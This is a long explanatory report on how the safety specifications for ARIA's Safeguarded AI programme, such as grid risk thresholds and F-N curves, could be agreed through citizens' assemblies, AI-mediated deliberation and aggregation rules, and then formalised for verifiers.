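# Agreeing the safety specifications for guaranteed-safe AI through collective deliberation

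## The problem, ARIA's 2024 call and what became of it

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach that seeks a checkable, quantitative guarantee that an AI system meets a stated safety specification. The specification is a precise mathematical statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. Much other safety work is empirical. Developers try a system on many inputs, train away the bad behaviour they find, and hope the system behaves well on the inputs they never tried. Guaranteed-safe AI is modelled on nuclear power and passenger aviation, where operators have to show with numbers that the chance of a disaster is below some limit.

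Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Most of the work is mathematics and software, but somebody also has to decide what the specification says and how much risk it allows. In October 2024, ARIA asked economists, lawyers and political scientists how people with conflicting interests could deliberate about this together and reach a legitimate decision, meaning one that those affected have good reason to accept even if they disagree with it.

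### How a gatekeeper works

ARIA's original plan centred on the gatekeeper, a system that lets another AI act only where a proof shows that the AI's actions meet the safety specification. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals that posed this report's question, describes a gatekeeper as made up of a formal world model, safety specifications, and several machine-learning components that propose ways of doing a task and generate guarantees about them.

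Balancing an electricity grid is one of the uses ARIA had in mind. The world model is a formal description of how the system's surroundings behave, including the uncertainties. For a grid, it would cover how demand changes with the weather, how often generators fail and how much current a line can carry. The specification might require that the probability of a blackout reaching a hospital stays below one in ten thousand per year (an invented figure). An AI then proposes a controller, which is a policy for which generators run when. A verifier tests this controller against the specification within the world model. If the test succeeds, it produces a proof certificate, which ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes as an efficiently checkable argument that the controller, combined with the world model, satisfies its specification. The gatekeeper does not let the controller run without a certificate.

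In symbols, write $W$ for the world model, $\pi$ for the controller and $H$ for the harmful event. The simplest specification is

$$P_W(H \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the risk threshold, the highest probability of the harm that the specification allows. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that has guided the programme since May 2026, mentions another form, which bounds the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. One way to write it is $P_W(H \mid \pi) - P_W(H \mid \pi_0) \le \varepsilon$, with $\pi_0$ for inaction. The choice between the two has consequences. On a grid that already fails often, the first form might rule out every controller, while the second charges the AI only with the harm it adds.

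The scheme relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. If it falls along every path the system can take, the system settles down. Finding such a function for a complicated machine can be very hard, but checking a candidate is much easier. An untrusted AI can therefore search for one, as long as people trust the small program that checks the result. The guarantee need not be a hard bound. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), an August revision of the original thesis, widened the research to include estimates of probability that are correct only in the limit, provided that they use adversarial training.

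### What the proof leaves open

A proof certificate establishes that if the world behaves as $W$ describes, the probability of $H$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The world model may be wrong, which is a serious worry but a technical one, because engineers can compare the model with incoming observations and raise an alarm when the two diverge. But they can't learn what $H$ and $\varepsilon$ ought to be by observing the grid, and a proof can be valid even if it concerns the wrong harm. Choosing $H$ and $\varepsilon" means deciding, for example, whether it is worse to cut off one hospital that has its own generator or ten thousand homes in January, and how much more customers should pay to halve the risk.

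Better provers make this more pressing. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, because these are the parts people still have to read and judge themselves.

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already set such thresholds without much public discussion. They use F-N curves, which plot how often events causing at least $N$ deaths occur, and require an installation to stay under a limit line such as $F(N) \le C/N^{a}$. Choosing $a$ and $C$ involves value judgements. With $a = 1$, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer; with $a = 2$, it must be a hundred times rarer. People may be content to let a regulator choose these values when it has a clear mandate and a long record of accidents to go by. High-stakes AI mostly has neither, which is why ARIA wanted to extend the method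 to AI and asked how to elicit the curves from society.

### The call of 15 October 2024

The call was labelled TA1.4, for the fourth part of the programme's first technical area, and titled "Sociotechnical Integration". ARIA had at first placed this work with machine learning. In the August revision, ARIA moved it to the area that builds the programme's shared tools, reasoning that applications could not succeed without it. As a result, the work was outside the machine-learning strand when ARIA cancelled that strand fifteen months later.

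ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams, for up to 18 months from March 2025. Applicants had until 2 January 2025 to submit a proposal of up to four pages, and their solutions did not have to involve AI. All results, including software, had to be open to everyone, because ARIA saw the tools as "the platform for a global assurance mechanism" with which many parties could verify that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. A second phase, worth another £1 million, would evaluate the effects of Safeguarded AI systems on society. ARIA expected to open that call around late 2026, when more of the technology would exist to evaluate.

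The first of ARIA's five example problems was to find the tools or processes that best let a representative group discuss, and then decide, the safety specifications, acceptable risk thresholds or conditions for success in a given field of use. Limiting the problem to one field makes it more tractable, because the group has to decide only what is acceptable for, say, a power grid or a clinical trial, rather than describe human values in general. But the group's decisions also had to be in a form that the programme's software could use. A verifier can't test a controller against a recommendation to "keep the risk to patients as low as reasonably possible", wise as that recommendation may be.

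ARIA pointed applicants to earlier attempts, including Polis, software that maps the spread of opinion in a large group, and the Alignment Assemblies of the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public input on AI. It also asked how to overcome the limits of such methods, and cited critics. One paper it listed concerns the stability of moral preferences. If people answer the same moral question differently on different days, a risk threshold that software extracts from their answers will look precise but reflect noise. Another paper argues that AI alignment should go beyond preferences altogether.

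ARIA's second problem, bargaining, concerns disagreements that deliberation may narrow but not end. ARIA asked which social choice mechanisms or quantitative bargaining solutions could best handle "irreconcilable differences" in people's goals, risk tolerances and preferences. A social choice mechanism, or aggregation rule, is a fixed procedure, such as a voting rule, that turns many people's judgements into one collective decision.

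ARIA sketched two technical routes. One begins with reach-avoid specifications, which require a system to reach some good state without passing through a bad one. Suppose stakeholder $i$ wants the system to reach the set of states $G_i$ and avoid the set $U_i$. A trajectory $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$ satisfies this stakeholder if some state $x_t$ lies in $G_i$ and no state up to that point lies in $U_i$. A grid operator, a hospital and a steelworks will choose different sets, and there may be no trajectory that satisfies all of them. An aggregation method would combine their demands into a single function that scores every trajectory, giving the AI a single objective.

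The alternative is to compare whole policies. A policy lies on the Pareto frontier if no other policy serves one stakeholder better without serving another worse. Machine learning can help to map this frontier, but it usually contains many policies, and some rule has to pick one. John Nash's classic bargaining solution, for instance, picks the policy that maximises

$$\prod_i \bigl(u_i(\pi) - d_i\bigr),$$

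where $u_i(\pi)$ is the value of the policy to stakeholder $i$ and $d_i$ is what that stakeholder gets if the talks collapse. The formula is neat, but somebody has to supply the numbers, and a party with little to lose from a collapse gets a better deal for it. Negotiators in a wage dispute may accept that. It is much less obvious that patients should get a weaker safety guarantee because they have nowhere else to go. So a bargaining solution does not get rid of the question of legitimacy, which comes back as a question about the rule.

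The other questions on the list were broader. ARIA asked how society could govern these systems through representation, accountability and explanation, and mentioned the F-N curves in that context. It also asked what internal rules would ensure that a research organisation kept considering the risks to outsiders, especially when deciding on releases or on experiments that might leak powerful malware. Finally, it asked how to share the gains justly and limit unemployment if the technology automated a lot of valuable work, and suggested insurance for particular occupations as one possibility.

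ARIA would judge each project by how far it shaped the design and use of Safeguarded AI systems, during the programme and above all after it. It expected this influence to come through four kinds of output:

- mathematical theories, which could serve as the problems on which the programme would train its verification models;
- algorithms, which could go straight into the software for world models and specifications;
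- decision-making processes in a legally workable form, which the organisation running the machine-learning work could adopt in its bylaws;
- philosophical or strategic insights that bear on decisions about such systems.

### The six projects

ARIA funded six teams, the most that the call allowed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the sociotechnical work gives their projects and leaders.

| Lead | Institution | Project |
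|---|---|---|
| Aviv Ovadya | AI & Democracy Foundation | Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure |
| Markus Brill | University of Warwick | Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Institute for Law & AI | Law-following AI |
| Alex Petropoulos | Centre for Future Generations | AI-enabled Governance Models for Advanced AI R&D Organisations |
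| Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe | Meaning Alignment Institute | Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society |
| Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe; Yang Zhang | University of Birmingham; CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security | Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification |

Two of them bear directly on who decides the specification and how: "Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure", led by Ovadya, and "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems", led by Brill. They correspond closely to the first two problems in the call. Ovadya's project is about how to turn public deliberation into a specification, and Brill's is about how to combine people's conflicting judgements about acceptable risk. The AI & Democracy Foundation does a second piece of work under the ARIA programme, on building democratic accountability into the governance of AI organisations.

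### The programme changes course

In the spring of 2025 machine learning was still central to the programme. ARIA (2025) planned to award an £18 million grant to one organisation, which would host the entire machine-learning research agenda under strict governance and security. In November it cancelled the competition. The programme's director at the time, David "davidad" Dalrymple, explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He had come to think ARIA would more likely than not select no team, because many of the abilities it wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway.

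The applications strand changed next. It had aimed to demonstrate AI working on physical systems such as energy networks, with quantitative guarantees, as a far less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This undermines the gatekeeper idea more than the cancelled grant does, because a gatekeeper gives little protection once people can get the same capability without it. ARIA let the existing application projects finish, dropped the planned second round for physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. It has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, more than six times the budget of the whole sociotechnical call.

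During these changes, Dalrymple became technical adviser and Ammann became director. Ammann had helped to run the programme as its technical specialist since before it began. ARIA said the contracts, funding and objectives of the tooling projects, which include TA1.4, would stay the same.

Version 2.0 of the thesis followed in May 2026. According to Ammann, the original thesis aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifiable gatekeepers. She now thinks a timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely, and has shifted the programme towards making society more resilient. The £18 million went to the tools.

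Ammann still wants both bargaining solutions and processes that let diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks and safety specifications. She adds that information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is often partial or uncertain in real cases, a complication the 2024 call left out. She also asks how one institution can rely on a proof supplied by another. For example, a regulator who receives a certificate from a vendor needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system being sold.

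Her test of success is also new. She asks for specifications that come "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", and for institutions with enough legitimacy and accountability to act on the proofs. The first requirement sets a hypothetical standard. In 2024 ARIA had stressed representative processes of deliberation and decision, and anyone can check whether such a process took place. It is much harder to establish what a public would endorse on reflection. Experts might write a specification that meets the standard without asking anybody, and a well-run panel might miss it because its members misread the mathematics. The thesis gives no way to measure how close a specification comes. Deliberation among well-informed citizens is probably the best evidence one could get, but it would not settle whether a specification meets the standard.

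In 2024, the case for deliberation was that if powerful AI had to pass through gatekeepers under internationally agreed norms, whoever wrote the specifications would hold power over nearly everyone, and a public process could make that power acceptable. Without that international consensus, a specification binds only those who choose to adopt it or whose regulator requires it. Deliberation then has the narrower task of helping a grid operator or health authority that wants a certified system to reflect the public's view of risk. This may also be an easier place to start, since such bodies already exist and are accountable to someone.

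The turn to cybersecurity fits this task badly. Formal methods deliver "mathematical proof that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification" (ARIA, 2026), and few people outside the field will dispute the specification for a cryptographic library. Containing AI agents, one aim of the eight new projects, is more contentious because people disagree about what an agent should be free to do. Ammann's list of possible applications also includes hospital triage and electricity dispatch, where people do disagree about risk. But ARIA cancelled the round that would have taken physical applications further, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027.

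Cancelling the grant also left two of the four outputs without their first intended users. ARIA had wanted the mathematical theories for training its verification models, and the bylaws for the organisation that would have received the £18 million. Other laboratories could still adopt such bylaws, as ARIA had hoped in its call, but ARIA can no longer make this a condition of the grant.

### Where the projects and the second phase stand

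With a March 2025 start and an 18-month term, the six sociotechnical projects would have ended in September 2026, but the actual date may have been later. ARIA allowed up to eight weeks for signing contracts after it notified applicants in February 2025, and its procurement notice, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), excluded renewal but let the agency add funding, scope and duration to any contract. In September 2026 ARIA listed some of the programme's theory projects as closed and others as active, so projects within one strand do not all end together. There was no announcement of an end or an extension for the six sociotechnical projects on the programme page in late November 2026 or on the funding page on 3 December.

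The second phase had not opened either. On 3 December 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page listed one open call, for cybersecurity, and the sociotechnical call appeared only in its archive. ARIA has not announced there that it has dropped the £1 million evaluation, but in May Ammann described the whole tooling area as fully funded and did not mention a second phase. The programme is due to end at the end of 2027, so even if the call opened now, an evaluation of the programme's effects on society would have about a year to run.

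## How citizens' assemblies and AI-assisted deliberation produce an agreed text

In its call, ARIA asked for processes that would let a representative group settle a safety specification. The established process of this kind is the citizens' assembly, in which a group chosen by lottery to mirror a population hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Most software for online deliberation takes over one or two of an assembly's steps.

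### The steps of an assembly

An assembly starts with an authority that wants a decision. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), the assembly needs a remit, which is the question to answer, and a constituent population, on whose behalf it answers. For the power grid, the remit might be how often an automated controller may let a hospital lose mains power, and how much more customers should pay to make that rarer. This wording assumes that there will be an automated controller.

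Organisers then invite a large random sample of the population and draw the members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, income and region. Nobody can buy or campaign for a seat, which gives outsiders a good reason to trust the result. But many people decline the invitation, and the draw can only correct for traits that the organisers record. If people who distrust AI are more likely to decline, an assembly can match the census and still trust the controller more than the population does.

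Members next hear evidence from experts. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) notes that Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which began in 2016, heard a diverse range of experts. Without this step, critics could easily dismiss the result as uninformed. Members of a grid assembly would have to learn what a probability of one in ten thousand per year means before they could sensibly prefer it to one in a thousand. Learning this takes time, and whoever picks the experts gains influence.

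The members then talk in small groups. A woman whose mother depends on a home ventilator can explain why she fears power cuts in January, and she has to hear from a steelworker what higher prices would do to his job. This exchange of reasons is the main difference between an assembly and a poll. It also keeps assemblies small, and it doesn't always work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) points out that some people are heard more than others, that some take extreme positions to gain influence, and that research on assemblies has found both better and worse decisions.

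Somebody has to merge the groups' notes into one text, which the whole assembly can then amend. Outsiders see little of this drafting, even though changing "less than once in a thousand years" to "as rarely as practicable" can undo weeks of work. Finally, the members vote on each recommendation. The count shows how much dissent remains, but the result is rarely binding. The Irish assembly recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, but the change still required parliament's approval and a referendum in 2018.

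Public deliberation can produce a formula. In the early 2000s, Americans began to worry that the rules for allocating donor kidneys were unfair. Tessler and colleagues (2026) recount the many rounds of consultation that followed, which led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years, and an AI system would be obsolete long before then.

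The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between equality, mass participation and careful deliberation. Assemblies achieve equality and careful deliberation by giving up mass participation. Online deliberation is meant to restore some of that participation.

### Deliberation as a loop

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes online deliberation as a loop. The platform collects ideas, which are short texts that participants write, and attitudes, which are what other participants think of those ideas. It then reports the state of opinion to everyone, and people respond with new ideas. The paper considers written discussions among tens of thousands of people who log in whenever they like.

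The attitudes form a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each idea. In this invented example, 1 means the person approves of the idea, 0 means they don't, and ★ means they never answered.

| | A: No hospital loses power for over a minute | B: Bills rise by 5% at most | C: Homes with medical equipment go last | D: Factories get an hour's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | ★ |
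| Ben | 1 | 0 | ★ | ★ |
| Chloe | 1 | ★ | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | ★ | 0 | 1 | ★ |
| Eve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gaps arise because people come and go and new ideas keep arriving, until there are too many for anyone to read. Polis, the opinion-mapping software that ARIA mentioned in its call, fills each gap with the average of the answers the idea received. Dev therefore counts as 0.75 in favour of A, and Ana as 0.5 in favour of D. More sophisticated predictions are possible, but Grossi sees a democratic problem in all of them, because they attribute to people attitudes they never agreed to. The alternative is to choose carefully whom to ask about which idea next. That choice matters too, because an idea that few people see has little chance of succeeding.

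Reporting back is also hard. Suppose the screen has room for two ideas. Write $A_i$ for the set of ideas that person $i$ approves and $X$ for the selection. One scoring rule aims at proportionality, and gives each person diminishing credit for every further idea they like:

$$S_{\text{prop}}(X) = \sum_i \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{|A_i \cap X|}\right),$$

where a person who likes nothing in $X$ adds zero. Another rule, coverage, just counts the people who like at least one idea in $X$.

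Suppose Ben likes C, Dev likes A, and only Eve likes B or D. A and C together then have a proportional score of 6, against 5 for A and B, so the platform shows A and C, neither of which Eve supports. Under the coverage rule, A and B win because each of the five people likes at least one of them. But Ana, Ben and Dev never saw D. If all three would have liked it, A and D score 6.5 and also cover everyone, so D should be shown under either rule.

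A real deliberation can produce too many statements for a computer to try every selection. For example, there are more than $10^{17}$ ways to pick ten statements from 275. Algorithms can find a nearly optimal set, but they can't determine whether the two statements that four people agree on should fill the whole screen or leave half of it to Eve.

### Polis and the Habermas Machine

Once Polis has filled the gaps, it treats each participant as a point in a space with one dimension per idea. It flattens this space to two dimensions, keeping the points as close as it can to their original positions, and sorts nearby points into opinion groups. Participants get a map that shows which statements divide the groups and which unite them. Grossi objects that the flattening method was not designed for yes-or-no answers, and that some people may end up in a group whose centre is far from their own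 views. Somebody still has to turn the map into a text, because Polis does not write one.

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes statements for a group to vote on. Each participant first writes a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many candidate statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. A conventional voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the highest-ranked drafts. The participants then rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts for another vote.

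Tessler and colleagues ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs who had some training and the promise of a bonus. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers corrected for length.

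The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group for and against a position. This gap grew by about eight percentage points after mediation, but did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. It also seemed to grow when a human mediator's statement won, so the increase may be due to mediation rather than to AI. The AI's statements also reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms.

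In April and May 2023, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects assembly members by lottery, recruited 200 people who mirrored the UK population for a virtual citizens' assembly. They met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions in groups. Each group ended with a non-binding statement on each question. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly skipped the evidence stage, which people can do without when discussing a familiar topic like Brexit, but few have a view on whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a blackout is acceptable.

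In principle the method could serve much larger groups, though this still needs testing. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables. The machine would find common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, then across the clusters, and participants could inspect the statements at every level. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, identifies human attention as the remaining limit, because people must still read, write and come back as the discussion evolves.

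### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. Even after moderators cut the statements to 275, at least 86% of the possible votes on them were missing.

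Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated shares of the groups that agreed with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

The team kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, which takes roughly 85% agreement in both groups. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.57 and fail, even if more than four in five participants agreed. The team then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. According to Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023), this produced a constitution of 75 principles. A small research model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules, and did equally well in language and mathematics tests.

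Consensus came partly from leaving out disputed statements. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of the project, describes two that were excluded, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. A chatbot can work without a principle on this question, but a grid controller needs a risk threshold, because a specification without one permits any level of risk.

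OpenAI's exercise was closer to a survey. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience.

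Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal review adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The participants did not deliberate together or weigh one principle against another, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with them. OpenAI had tried a broader approach in 2023, funding ten teams to design procedures for public participation. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed that programme, found that the teams shared largely unspoken assumptions, and recommended looking for other forms of participation, perhaps outside the technology industry.

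### How much power the public gets

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for such exercises, the Democracy Levels, which measures how much of a decision an authority has handed over. Ovadya also leads ARIA's project on deliberative specifications. Applied to the grid, the levels look like this:

| Level | What the public process does | Who sets the grid's risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The operator |
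| L1 | Informs the decision | The operator, after reading an assembly's advice |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The assembly, unless the operator uses an agreed procedure to amend or veto |
| L3 | Binds the authority | The assembly, without a veto, if its decision is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding assembly that meets whenever, say, the operator replaces the controller |
| L5 | Governs itself | Public bodies that also decide when and how assemblies meet |

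Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's experiment at L1, since the company used just one of the public's clauses to train a deployed model. OpenAI's exercise also belongs at L1. Anthropic could have reached L2 if it had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the public's statements.

L2 is demanding for a safety specification because the authority must be able to implement the public's decision as it stands. A request for a "reasonably low" risk is only advice, even if the operator is willing to obey it. An assembly that wants more power therefore has to take part in formalisation, where the meaning of its text can still get lost. A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an authority may commit itself to a bad decision by agreeing to be bound by a badly run process.

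### Language models between citizens

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should stay "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". Their main reason is that a model's consensus statement gives people who dislike it less reason to accept it than a majority vote gives the losing side. Voters can see how the votes were counted, but participants can't inspect the computation behind the statement or rule out that someone else steered the model with adversarial inputs. Lazar and Manuali also suspect that some statements win approval because they are vague enough to hide disagreement, and that the good results depend on friendly participants and low stakes.

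Grossi shares the concern about transparency and, where legitimacy matters, would lean towards a simpler algorithm even if it works somewhat less well. Summaries may also drop unusual views. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might group these under a general category or leave them out. For a safety specification, comments like these could be the only warning of a particular harm.

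People also disagree about the goal of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays an objection by the scholar Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise, revise, approve or reject. A statement can also record where the group agrees and disagrees. This is a good reply for small groups. People's review of the statements resembles the checking of an untrusted AI's proofs in guaranteed-safe AI, but a proof checker examines every step, whereas a participant can only tell whether the text reflects her own view unless she reads everyone else's opinions. She could do that in a group of five but not among 1,000 people, and Tessler and colleagues concede that it is already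 hard to tell whether a statement on that scale rests on opinions that the model made up.

They also concede that the machine relies on participants being sincere. A steelworks with money at stake has a strong incentive to exaggerate, and may learn which exaggerations work. Some people may also reject the process however good it is. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that certain groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation.

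So the objection is strong when a model represents thousands of people in a binding decision, but fairly weak when it drafts a text for a small group whose members then vote on it. Lazar and Manuali themselves think models could help governments by summarizing public submissions, provided the summaries become reliable, and could improve informal public debate.

### Answers that change between sessions

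Even a perfect summary of people's answers is of little use if those answers soon change. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024), the paper ARIA listed on this problem in its call, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers between 10% and 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

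How much this matters depends on the margin. Suppose that a share $q$ of an assembly favours a proposal, and that on any given day each member has a probability $p$ of voting against their settled view. The expected vote in favour is

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p.$$

With $q = 0.6$ and $p = 0.15$, the expected share in favour is 57%. If the errors are independent, an assembly of 100 would lose this majority on about one day in 30. If 52% were in favour instead of 60%, it would lose the majority on about two days in five.

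A cut-off like the one in Anthropic's experiment is more sensitive to errors. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81 and passes. If 7% of answers are errors, it scores 0.71 and fails. Such errors always move the vote towards an even split, so a rule that requires near-unanimity will reject some statements that nearly everyone supports.

People are supposed to change their minds when they deliberate, but a single vote before and another after can't distinguish learning from wavering. The groups in the Habermas Machine study that only read one another's opinions help a little in telling the two apart, because their overall agreement stayed steady. Individual members may still have switched in opposite directions. OpenAI says its own methods do not yet capture shifts over time.

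Inconsistent answers are a larger problem for a risk threshold, because a member who wavers between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand changes their answer tenfold. An assembly could vote on the number twice, a week apart and with no new evidence, and publish both results. If the results differ widely, recommending a range would represent the members' views more accurately than a single number.

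## Turning an agreement into a formal specification

Formalisation translates an assembly's recommendation from ordinary language into a formula that a verifier can use. For example, an assembly might vote by a large majority that an AI balancing the power grid must not make serious blackouts more likely. Almost everyone can support this recommendation, partly because it leaves most of the hard questions unanswered.

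### From the sentence to a formula

Engineers first have to define a serious blackout. Suppose they choose a power cut that leaves at least 50,000 homes dark for at least an hour. If $x$ is the number of homes without power and time runs in hours, the event over one year is

$$H = \mathbf{F}_{[0,8760]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}\,(x \ge 50{,}000).$$

This is signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. $\mathbf{F}$ ("finally") means at some moment in the interval, and $\mathbf{G}$ ("globally") means at every moment in it. So $H$ happens if the number of dark homes stays at 50,000 or more for a full hour starting at any point in the year.

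This definition has consequences the members may not have wanted. A village of 400 homes can lose power for a week without this counting as a serious blackout, and a controller that meets the specification may cut off 49,000 homes for three days. Yet the formula counts a rota of cuts as serious even if no household loses power for more than 20 minutes.

The next choice is the period the risk limit covers. A yearly limit restricts only the total risk for the year, so a controller could take nearly all of it in the coldest week. It also doesn't cover later years, and a controller that postpones maintenance may lower this year's risk but raise the risk five years from now. A ten-year period would include that later risk, but the world model would have to predict demand and weather a decade ahead.

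"More likely" also needs a baseline. The engineers compare the AI with the existing control room. ARIA suggests doing nothing as the baseline, but a grid that nobody balances soon fails, so almost any controller would pass. The engineers still have to decide whether to use the control room as it is today or as it would become with better forecasts. If they use today's, the AI could meet the specification while performing worse than the people it replaced would have by then.

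Finally, the engineers need a probability limit. Taken literally, the sentence allows no increase at all. But suppose the engineers know only that the control room's yearly risk lies between 1.9% and 2.1%, while a certificate shows that the controller's risk is at most 1.95%. The AI may well be safer, but nobody can prove it, so a strict rule would reject it. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would let it through, at the price of up to one extra serious blackout in a thousand years. The specification is then

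$$P_W(H \mid \pi) - P_W(H \mid \pi_0) \le 0.001,$$

with today's control room as $\pi_0$. It covers the country as a whole, so a controller could make cities safer and double the risk in the Highlands. If the members meant that no region should be worse off, each region needs its own limit. Members who voted for the sentence have not voted on any of these choices.

### Limits for blackouts of every size

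The cut-off at 50,000 homes causes some of the worst gaps, and an F-N curve would remove it by limiting blackouts of every size at once. Let $F_\pi(N)$ be the expected number of blackouts per year that leave at least $N$ homes dark for an hour under the controller $\pi$. The specification becomes

$$F_\pi(N) - F_{\pi_0}(N) \le \frac{C}{N^a} \quad \text{for every } N.$$

Suppose the assembly keeps its limit of 0.001 at 50,000 homes. The exponent $a$ then determines how many extra blackouts per year the controller may cause at every other size:

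| Homes without power | Limit with $a=1$ | Limit with $a=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| At least 500 | 0.1 | 10 |
| At least 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| At least 50,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| At least 500,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

With $a=2$, the specification is much stricter about the largest blackouts, but small places may have up to ten extra power cuts a year as a result. Someone who worries about a blackout paralysing the capital will like this steeper curve more than a villager will.

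Deaths are the usual measure, but to count them the engineers would need a model of who dies in a power cut, which would add uncertainty to every result. Homes that lose power are easier to count, but counting them gives a holiday cottage the same weight as the home of someone on a ventilator.

The curve doesn't protect particular people either. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, distinguish societal risk, the probability of an event with many deaths, from individual risk, the yearly probability that a given person dies. A household at the end of a weak line could suffer in every small blackout while the national curve stays within its limits. Protecting that household requires a separate limit on individual risk.

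### Who can read the formula

Somebody now has to check that the formula matches what the assembly meant. This check matters more now that proofs are becoming much easier to produce. Verifying a single operating-system kernel once took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude has written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

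The obvious safeguard is to show members the formula, perhaps with an English translation, and ask whether they approve. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can judge such formulas. Sixty-two adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, judged 30 specifications for a team in a simple game of capture the flag. For each one, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey it. Participants saw each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, and earned money for correct answers.

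On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would probably have scored slightly better. When a specification allowed a defeat, people were wrong more often than right, perhaps because they found one winning plan and stopped looking. They preferred the English text, but it did not make them more accurate. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong.

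The participants were new to the task, and an assembly could spend longer on training. But programmers also struggle to judge whether conditions on short programs are correct. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten functions each, with a condition that a language model had written for each function's output. The programmers recognised correct conditions 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, with similar confidence.

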